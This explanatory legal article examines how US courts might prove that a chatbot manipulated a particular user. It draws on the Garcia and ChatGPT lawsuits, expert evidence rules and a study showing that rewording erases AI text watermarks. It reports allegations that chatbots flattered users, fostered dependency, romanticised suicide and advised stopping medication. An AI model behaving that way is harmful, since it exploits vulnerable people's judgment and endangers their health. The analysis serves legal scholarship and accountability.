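# How courts could establish that an AI system manipulated a specific person

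## What has to be proved

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then tune to give answers people prefer. Since October 2024, users and bereaved families in the United States have sued chatbot companies, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk with fictional characters. The complaints allege that a chatbot led a particular person to suicide, delusion, violence or a ruinous decision.

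Much of what these complaints describe would be called manipulation in everyday speech, but that is rarely the legal term. A plaintiff does not need to prove manipulation to win most of the claims now before US courts, and proving it may not be enough.

Robin, an invented user, is 24 and takes medication that a doctor prescribed. Over four months and 5,000 chatbot replies, Robin comes to trust the bot more than the doctor, then stops the medication and ends up in hospital.

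In at least one real suit much like this, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment rather than by giving them reasons or accurate information. Philosophers roughly agree on this definition but disagree about what exactly goes wrong. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from the setting the influencer thinks is right for that person. Making a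 friend feel guilty is therefore manipulative if the speaker thinks the friend has nothing to feel guilty about.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, emphasize concealment instead. In their account, a manipulator covertly steers a decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the target decides. This account and Noggle's can lead to different conclusions about a chatbot. Suppose the bot keeps telling Robin, who is lonely, that nobody else understands them, and Robin notices the flattery and enjoys it. Little here is hidden, so a concealment test is hard to satisfy. The case meets Noggle's test, provided that somebody was trying to move Robin's feelings away from what they should be.

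Persuasion differs from all this because it works through reasons. If the bot lists the drug's real side effects, and Robin weighs them and decides to stop, the bot has informed or persuaded Robin, even if the decision turns out badly.

Bad information also differs from manipulation. A bot that wrongly assures Robin that stopping is safe may do just as much damage, but Robin is then reasoning normally from a false premise. A Florida pastor's complaint falls near the line between the two. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. That allegation describes bad information, but he also alleges that the advice was often couched in spiritual guidance. If the religious framing made him trust the advice, his case starts to look like manipulation.

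A claim may also rest on failure to intervene, as when Robin says the pills are in the bin and the bot carries on chatting. The wrong, if there is one, is what the bot or the company failed to do. In one suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI's defense includes the arguments that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. These are good answers to a claim that OpenAI failed to act, but weaker answers to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting.

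Real complaints combine these categories. The family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. The family also alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The first allegation concerns manipulation, and the second concerns failure to intervene. A jury could accept either without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

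Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The distortion must result from appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

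Because of the word "effect", a regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended the distortion, and the Act's recitals add that the provider need not have intended significant harm. But "purposefully" still applies to the technique itself, so it is arguable whether the rule covers a system that learned its techniques in training. Texas's 2025 AI statute is narrower, and forbids people to develop or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

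### What the legal claims require

Plaintiffs in the United States who allege manipulation sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, or under consumer-protection statutes, rather than for manipulation itself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleges that he had become addicted to Character.AI, particularly to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. The defendants, who included Google and the app's two founders, asked the judge to dismiss the case. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in its *Order* (2025), dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let all the others go forward. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind.

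A plaintiff in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with the boy, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. The judge found a duty anyway because, under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take care to reduce it. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew of the dangers and released the app anyway was enough to support that duty, and a negligence claim does not require proof of manipulation.

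Strict product liability requires even less proof about anyone's state of mind, because the maker of a defective product can be liable without knowing of the defect. But it applies only to products, and courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. The judge therefore treated Character.AI as a product so far as a claim arises from defects in the app, but not so far as it arises from the ideas or expressions within the app. Such defects include the app's failure to confirm users' ages and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms.

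Because of that distinction, even a damaging message in the transcript (the visible text of the conversation) might show only that the bot expressed an idea. Robin's lawyers would still have to trace the message to a design choice, such as training that rewarded agreement or a memory feature that stored Robin's grievances against the doctor.

For failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the missing warning caused the injury. A plaintiff who already knew the risk or never read an existing warning loses. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, and the court required no more at this early stage. Robin is an adult with no parent to make that argument, and would have to show that a warning from the company would have changed Robin's behaviour, perhaps after several weeks of trusting the bot over a doctor.

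Florida's statute on deceptive and unfair trade practices requires a deceptive act, causation and actual damage. In the case before the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the complaint alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that others posed as licensed therapists. It also alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real, but not specifically that he believed the therapists were licensed. The judge distinguished between the two and let the claim proceed on the characters' apparent humanity. A plaintiff must therefore show not only that the transcript contains a false statement, but also that the statement misled the particular user.

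Fraud and undue influence come closer to manipulation itself. To prove fraud, a plaintiff must generally show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement and meant the victim to rely on it, and that the victim reasonably did so and was harmed as a result. In federal court, the plaintiff must specify which statements were misleading, when they were made, and how they misled. Much manipulation doesn't qualify as fraud, because a bot can flatter a user or exploit their loneliness without asserting anything false.

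Undue influence has no such gap. California's law on the abuse of older and dependent adults defines it as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and produces an unfair result. Judges must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the outcome. This describes Robin's four months better than anything in negligence law does. But courts mostly use the doctrine to undo contracts, gifts and wills, and Robin signed nothing away. Robin also may not be a dependent adult.

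### Whose intent counts

Both philosophical accounts above assume a manipulator with aims. People disagree about whether a language model has aims in any meaningful sense, but the answer matters little in US law. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law on acting through others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent. In *Garcia* the judge noted that a chatbot is not a "person" whom the Bill of Rights protects. When a claim requires intent or knowledge, the plaintiff has to prove that the company had it.

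Plaintiffs' lawyers look for intent in the design. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represents several families, told reporters that the companies made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy above safety, The San Francisco Focal reports. If he is right, engineers and executives formed that intention about a product, before Robin ever opened an account. The lack of an intention toward Robin in particular doesn't harm a negligence or product claim, but it may defeat a fraud claim. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe while knowing otherwise, the company itself made the statement, and a jury can ask what its executives knew. But when the chatbot generates a false assurance to Robin, no one at the company knows about the statement.

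Knowledge of a danger is easier to prove than a wish to deceive, and company records can matter as much as anything in the conversation. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required actual knowledge, not just a careless or reckless failure to find out. The judge accepted that circumstantial evidence can establish actual knowledge. It was plausible to infer that Google had it because employees had allegedly written internal reports about the dangers LaMDA posed to users. LaMDA is an earlier language model from which Character.AI allegedly descends.

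The lack of a human speaker also weakens the companies' free speech defense. The *Garcia* defendants argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what the characters say. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech. The judge drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model. If nobody chose the words, they look less like protected speech but also less like a lie, so both sides have reason to be careful about how much human purpose they attribute to a reply. In the Florida State University litigation, a widow has also told a federal court that OpenAI cannot rely on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

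Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require scheming. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2022) argues that it is a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see their reasons. This fits a system that a company has tuned on users' approval fairly well. It also brings the philosophical idea close to negligence, which is the claim plaintiffs are bringing.

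### The links of proof

Whatever the claim, the evidence has to answer five questions, and a plaintiff who fails on any one of them will usually lose.

1. What did the system say? Robin remembers the bot's advice to stop the medication. The log, meaning the company's stored record of the conversation, including data the user never saw, may show something milder or something worse. OpenAI and the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, already disagree over what his logs show.

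2. Was that manipulative? In claims that do not depend on manipulation, the question becomes whether the conduct was careless or deceptive, or the design defective. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports a count by Mathias Habib's father: the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The count is evidence of what was in the conversation. Whether the repetition exploited a troubled boy, or followed from his own questions about Stoic philosophy, is a judgment that somebody has to make and defend.

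3. Can conduct of this kind cause this kind of harm in people at all? Lawyers call this general causation.

4. Did it cause the harm of this particular person? This is specific causation, and California juries approach it by asking whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In *Garcia*, the complaint itself contains a warning about how hard this can be. Sewell's parents took him to a therapist, who allegedly did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

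5. Is the cause something for which the company must answer? Here belong the arguments over duty, over whether the harm came from the app's design or from ideas expressed in it, and over whether some later act was a superseding cause that breaks the legal chain. OpenAI might say that an adult chose to stop taking a drug against a doctor's orders. Robin's lawyers would reply that the bot had spent four months undermining that doctor.

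The distinction between general and specific causation comes from litigation over drugs and toxic chemicals. Scientists established long ago that asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Whether one company's asbestos caused one man's cancer is a separate question. A chatbot plaintiff can fail to prove either kind of causation. Months of agreeable replies may lead some people to abandon treatment, but Robin, who hated the side effects, might have stopped anyway. Or Robin's psychiatrist may be quite sure that the bot was to blame, while research has yet to show that chatbots can have this effect. Courts in toxic-exposure cases usually require proof of general causation first, because one person's history cannot by itself rule out coincidence. The trials over social media and young people's mental health have raised the same two questions.

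### How sure a court has to be

The usual civil standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not and is far lower than the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. A jury that thinks it 55 percent likely that the chatbot was a substantial factor in Robin's collapse should find for Robin on that point, even though it would be wrong in nearly half of such cases. Some remedies require stronger proof. In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the usual civil standard and the criminal one.

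Applying this standard to a chain of five links raises a puzzle that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out in 1977 and legal scholars still argue over. Suppose the jurors are 80 percent confident of each link and the links are independent. Their confidence in all five should then be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the story as a whole is probably false. To be more than half sure of the whole story, they would need to be about 87 percent confident of each link. Yet US judges generally tell juries to apply the standard to each element separately, and under that instruction 80 percent confidence in each is enough for Robin to win.

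In practice the links are not independent. If an employee wrote in an internal email that the model turns vulnerable users against their doctors, a juror would be more confident in several links at once. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to distrust any case in which every step is merely plausible.

Plausibility is also the standard at the earliest stage of a lawsuit. On a motion to dismiss, a federal judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. Garcia met that standard without having to prove that a character encouraged her son to die or that the app caused his death.

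### Where the lawsuits stand

None of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's injury. They concern pleadings and procedure.

*Garcia* ended without a verdict because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the companies also agreed to settle related suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. Later plaintiffs can still use the May 2025 order as an example of how to plead such a case, but it contains no findings of fact for them to rely on.

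The largest group of cases is in California. In November 2025, seven sets of plaintiffs asked the state's courts to manage their suits against OpenAI together, arguing that the suits involved the same defendants, the same product and the same version of it. Their petition alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through a memory that stockpiled intimate details, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of what is true or good for them. The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, identifies the allegedly defective product as GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

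On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, granted coordination of twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number JCCP 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported coordination, while two plaintiffs, Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, had opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy left out a thirteenth case because he had no information that its lawyers had given proper notice, and he paused the other twelve until a trial judge took over.

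By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would rule out strict product liability but would not affect negligence claims.

Coordinating their cases lets thirty-three plaintiffs share the cost of finding out how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and of hiring experts on whether such a model can harm people. Each plaintiff still has to prove that the model harmed them. Someone in Robin's position would need their own medical records, logs and account of what would have happened otherwise.

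In a related federal case, the Soelberg suit, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in favor of parallel state proceedings against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. The fifth link is harder to prove when the user kills someone else, because the user's own violent act comes between the chatbot and the victim.

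Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits that share long passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as false advertising. OpenAI allegedly told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency.

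Of all the pending suits, these address manipulation most directly, and they may also be the easiest to prove. A state that sues over deceptive marketing can often obtain penalties without showing that the deception injured any named person, so it may never have to establish specific causation. For the same reason, a state's victory would do little to help Robin, who would still have to prove what caused the hospitalization.

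## The rules for admitting expert testimony

Robin will need experts to prove causation, and probably to explain how the bot's replies could influence a person. Suppose Robin's lawyers hire a psychologist who has read the transcript and is ready to testify that the bot manipulated Robin into giving up the medication. A judge has to decide whether to allow this testimony before a jury hears it.

Ordinary witnesses can mostly testify only about what they saw and heard. Experts may give opinions about events they never witnessed, and jurors often can't tell a sound opinion from a bad one given confidently. Lawyers choose and pay their own experts, and can consult several before finding one whose opinion helps their case. Cross-examination exposes some weak opinions, but American judges do not rely on it alone.

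In federal court, each side's hired experts first sign reports that set out their opinions, the data and reasoning behind them, and their fees. The other side's lawyers question each expert under oath at a deposition and then ask the judge to exclude some or all of the testimony. The judge reads the arguments, sometimes holds a hearing, and then admits all, part or none of the testimony. If the judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on causation, the plaintiff often loses the case without a trial.

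### Rule 702 and *Daubert*

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions. The witness must have genuine expertise, which can come from experience as well as study. The side offering the witness must also show the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

- The expertise will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
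- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A December 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule, but the standard is older. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains that many courts had treated these conditions as matters for the jury to weigh. The amendment made clear that the judge must first decide whether they are met.

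The standard applies to the method rather than the conclusion. A judge who doubts that the bot manipulated Robin may still admit the psychologist's testimony if the method is probably sound. The 2023 amendment also reworded the last condition to discourage experts from claiming more than their methods support. A judge might let the psychologist testify that the replies resemble the tactics of controlling partners, but not that the bot certainly caused Robin to stop the pills.

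Much of the case law on reliability goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. No published study had found that it caused such defects in humans, so their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because specialists did not generally accept the approach. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one of several considerations. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) divides these considerations into five factors.

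The first question is whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has. Testing the psychologist's method would mean collecting conversations that other people had already classified as manipulative or harmless, hiding the classifications, and checking how well the method sorts the conversations. Reading Robin's transcript, however carefully, doesn't count as a test. A method that would find manipulation in any transcript can't be tested, because no result could prove it wrong.

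Peer review and publication give other specialists a chance to find mistakes. The Court did not require publication, since good work may be too new or too specialized for a journal. Singh and Devi point out that trade secrets can also restrict what reviewers see of commercial AI tools.

The known or potential error rate covers both missed manipulation and false alarms. False alarms add up in a long transcript. A method that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless replies would flag about 250 in a harmless conversation as long as Robin's. An AI tool's error rate can also change with the data or the model, so a figure from one chatbot may not hold for another.

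Judges also consider whether standards control how experts use the method. Here, those standards would be written instructions on what counts as manipulation, how much context to read and how to handle borderline replies. Without them, two psychologists could claim to use the same method on Robin's transcript but apply it quite differently.

The last factor, general acceptance, depends on which experts count as the relevant community. For chatbot manipulation, clinical psychologists, persuasion researchers and computer scientists could all claim to be that community, and a technique that is routine for one group may be unknown to another.

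The Supreme Court meant the list to be flexible, so an expert doesn't have to satisfy a set number of factors. When the Bendectin case went back to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges excluded the experts again and gave weight to whether an expert's research predated the lawsuit. Testimony from a researcher who was publishing on chatbot influence before Robin sued would therefore be easier to get admitted than testimony from a psychologist who devised a checklist for the case.

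### The gap between data and opinion

Good data can still fail to support the opinion an expert draws from it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the electrical transformers he worked on. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice received massive doses of PCBs and developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, saying that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

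Chatbot research could easily leave a gap like that. An experiment in which a bot shifts people's political views in ten minutes is evidence that chatbots can persuade, but it is weak evidence that one led a particular person to stop taking medication after four months.

*Joiner* also requires appeals courts to defer to the trial judge on these rulings. The same expert might therefore be allowed to testify in one courtroom but not in another, and appeals courts could uphold both rulings.

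The psychologist might object that clinical judgment isn't laboratory science and that these tests don't suit it. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar objection in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which arose from a fatal tire blowout on a minivan. The plaintiffs' expert had examined the tire by sight and touch. He considered a tire like this one defective unless he found at least two of four signs of misuse. The Court held that judges must screen experience-based testimony too, although they may choose which *Daubert* factors suit it. It upheld the exclusion of the expert's testimony.

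Under an official note to Rule 702 from 2000, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules still quotes, witnesses who rely on their experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they reliably applied it to the facts. Twenty years of treating people in controlling relationships might qualify the psychologist to describe how isolation affects someone, but the psychologist would still have to explain why lessons learned from human partners apply to software.

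### General acceptance and California's test

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a murder defendant wanted to use a blood-pressure lie detector to support his claim of innocence. The court refused because the underlying principle had not "gained general acceptance in the particular field." Some states, including New York and Pennsylvania, still use a version of this test.

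Under *Frye*, judges rely largely on a profession's acceptance of a method instead of evaluating the science themselves. This makes it hard to admit testimony from new fields, where there may be no settled opinion, and does little to keep out a poor method that a whole profession accepts.

Rule 702 governs the federal chatbot suits, but the coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California court, where the main authority is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, a small dental implant company sued the university over a clinical trial. The company's expert estimated lost profits of $220 million to $1.2 billion by comparing it with the largest companies in the industry, although it had made about $100,000 in 1998. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of that estimate as speculative.

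In another set of coordinated suits, the *Social Media Cases* (2025), the Los Angeles County Superior Court quoted the *Sargon* test in a ruling on expert witnesses. The judge may examine whether the expert relied on a type of material that experts can reasonably use, whether that material supports the expert's reasons, and whether the opinion is speculative. But the judge may not choose between competing experts, settle scientific controversies or exclude an opinion as unpersuasive, because those matters belong to the jury.

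Two appeals court decisions discussed in that ruling show where the boundary between admissible and inadmissible testimony lies. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's non-Hodgkin's lymphoma on the father's exposure to diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge excluded three experts, partly because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may draw a reasoned conclusion from several kinds of evidence even if no published study has reached the same one, and that some analytical gap is inevitable when the science is incomplete. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" could never get to trial.

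In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), the plaintiffs' expert concluded that a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. He relied on one clinical trial whose investigators had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and he admitted that the finding could have been due to chance. He also left out observational studies that had found no such link in patients. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

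*Garner* is the better precedent for chatbot plaintiffs because their alleged injuries are also new. *Onglyza* shows the risk of building a case on one striking study, particularly if other studies disagree.

Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), California also requires that new scientific techniques be generally accepted by the relevant specialists, and *Sargon* did not change that. Courts have generally not applied this requirement to a clinician's ordinary opinion, so a psychiatrist who examines Robin would mainly have to satisfy *Sargon*. An expert who uses a new AI classifier, or claims to find manipulation in the model's internal computations, might also have to prove general acceptance.

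### Courts outside the United States

Judges in England and Wales hear nearly all civil cases without a jury, so they have less reason to exclude weak testimony and can give it little weight instead. Parties need the court's permission to use an expert. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that pays, and the judge can order both sides to share one expert.

In Germany, a civil-law country, the court normally appoints the expert and then decides for itself how much weight to give the report. A party can commission its own report, but the court generally treats it as part of that party's argument. Robin would have less say over who studied the transcript, and an unsound method could distort the ruling more if the court's own expert used it.

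### AI output without an expert

Instead of calling the psychologist, Robin's lawyers might run the transcript through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and have an assistant testify that it returned "manipulative, 94 percent." If an expert relied on that score, Rule 702 would apply to the classifier as well. If the assistant only reports the score, no rule clearly requires anyone to show that the classifier works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

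Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability conditions to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first draft of Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ran until February 2026. Most commentators thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the term would cover surveillance video and phone location data, which courts admit every day without an expert.

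Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence is being offered without an expert yet. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and found none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts may be true, since facial recognition is AI but not generative AI, and many evidence rulings never appear in published opinions.

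In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances other proof could suffice, such as convincing validation tests showing few errors. Under a draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If Robin's lawyers used a classifier validated only on short customer-service chats to analyze a four-month relationship, their evidence of validation in similar circumstances would be weak.

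The committee chose to consult technology experts at its fall meeting rather than send the revised draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Rule 707 is still a draft at the end of 2026, and if adopted it would bind only federal courts.

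Bellin would rather extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people said out of court. The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a program.

Neither proposal should keep the chatbot's own words from the jury. Rule 707 would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A classifier's assessment of the transcript fits that description, because Robin's lawyers would be asking the jury to believe it. They would offer the bot's advice about the medication as the act that caused the harm, not as something to believe, much as they might offer a threatening letter or a failed brake. If the advice was wrong, that would help their case. They would need to prove that the message is genuine, but not that the model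 is reliable.

Output from the same chatbot could fall on either side of this line. If Robin's lawyers later ask the chatbot whether it manipulated Robin and offer its answer as proof that it did, they are using it as an expert.

### How one AI technique fared

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company builds into a model's output so that software can recognize that output later. A watermark might help if Robin had only a pasted copy of a message and the company denied that its model wrote it. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested whether such evidence would satisfy *Daubert* and SP 800-86, a US government guide to collecting, examining, analyzing and reporting digital forensic evidence.

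Tamim and Khan tested three watermarking methods: KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. KGW and Unigram steer the model toward a secret list of preferred words, and the detector checks whether a text contains suspiciously many of them. SynthID-Text uses a more elaborate scoring system. The researchers generated 30 watermarked texts with each method, then had an AI model reword them while keeping the meaning close.

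| Method | Watermarked texts the detector caught | Reworded human texts it wrongly flagged | Rewordings that erased a detected watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

All three methods met the criteria for testability and peer review. They failed on error rate, because the measured rates were high and changed with the conditions, and on standards, because none existed for using watermarks as forensic evidence. They partly met the criterion of general acceptance, since researchers accept them but forensic examiners have not adopted them.

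The detectors always gave the same text the same score, but a detector can be consistently wrong. Tamim and Khan also built a 60-point scorecard from *Daubert* and SP 800-86, and Unigram got the highest score even though it missed the most watermarks. Its 40 points were just enough for a rating of "conditionally" ready for forensic use. A judge who checked off the factors without looking at the results could also overrate a detector that performs poorly.

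The detectors did poorly on untouched text partly because each text was only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The KGW and Unigram detectors required a count of preferred tokens four standard deviations above chance. If half the vocabulary is preferred, a 50-token text needs at least 40 preferred tokens, or 80 percent, to reach that level, while a 200-token text needs 129, or about 65 percent. The detectors would probably do better on longer messages, and Google's own system might do better too.

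Even so, an expert couldn't simply quote a better figure from longer texts. If the error rate depends this much on length and rewording, the expert has to know the rate for texts like the one in dispute. Courts have neglected this in the past. They routinely admitted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades before official reviews in 2009 and 2016 criticized the lack of validation.

### What the other side will ask

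Robin's psychologist, or anyone else who offers to testify about manipulation by an AI system, should expect questions like these at the deposition:

- What do you mean by "manipulated," and did you settle on that definition before you read the transcript?
- Who chose the replies you relied on? If Robin's lawyers picked out 60, what is in the other 4,940?
- How often does your method find manipulation in conversations that contain none, and who measured that?
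- Would a colleague who followed your written instructions, without knowing which side was paying, reach the same answer?
- Has anyone tested the method on conversations that lasted for months, with this version of the model?
- Robin hated the drug's side effects. How did you rule them out as the reason for stopping?
- Which parts of your opinion are outside your field? A psychologist may know what flattery does to a lonely person without knowing why the model produced it.
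- What could the transcript have contained that would have led you to conclude that the bot did *not* manipulate Robin?

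## Conversation logs and company records

Robin's psychologist needs a record of the conversation. Robin can export a copy from the chatbot account, and the company probably has its own log. The visible words should match, but the company's log may also contain the conditions that produced each reply. These can help show whether harmful advice came from the product's design, Robin's own instructions or chance.

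### What a log contains

A reply depends on more than the user's last message. Before each reply, the company's software assembles a long text as the model's input. It usually starts with system instructions, which the company writes and the user doesn't see, such as rules on tone or on what to do if someone mentions suicide. The software may add the user's standing preferences, facts that a memory feature saved from earlier chats, and as much of the current conversation as fits. The model then builds the reply one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one partly at random. Sampling settings control how random the choice is. Separate programs called safety classifiers may score messages for signs of self-harm or violence.

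Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the California claims, did not write out its reasoning first.

Exports differ between companies and change over time, but this is the usual pattern:

| Item | What it might show in Robin's case | In Robin's export? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and times | What the bot wrote, when and how often | Yes, except deleted chats |
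| Model version | Which model gave the advice | Often only a general name |
| System instructions | Whether the company's rules favored agreement or longer chats | Usually not |
| Stored memories | Whether the bot kept drawing on Robin's complaints about the doctor | Sometimes, but rarely as they stood on a given day |
| Sampling settings | How to rerun the conversation faithfully | No |
| Safety scores | Whether the company's software flagged the talk of stopping medication | No |
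| Hidden reasoning | What the model wrote before it replied | No, or only a summary |
| Edits and retries | Whether Robin reworded a question until the bot agreed | Partly |

The exact version matters because companies change a model without renaming it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update after a few days because the model had become too flattering. An exported conversation that lists only "GPT-4o" may not show whether the user was talking to the withdrawn version.

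Records of edits could help the company. If the bot refused nine times to endorse stopping the pills and agreed on the tenth, a transcript of only the final exchange would be badly misleading. Robin's standing preferences might also matter if Robin had told the bot never to recommend doctors.

Even the company's log may be incomplete. The company decides what to store and for how long, and it may calculate a safety score without keeping it.

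### Using a log in court

Whoever offers a log must first authenticate it by giving the judge enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. This standard is easy to meet under both federal and California rules. Robin can testify that a printout matches what was on the screen. If the user has died, the family has to rely on the device, the account details and facts in the messages that few other people knew.

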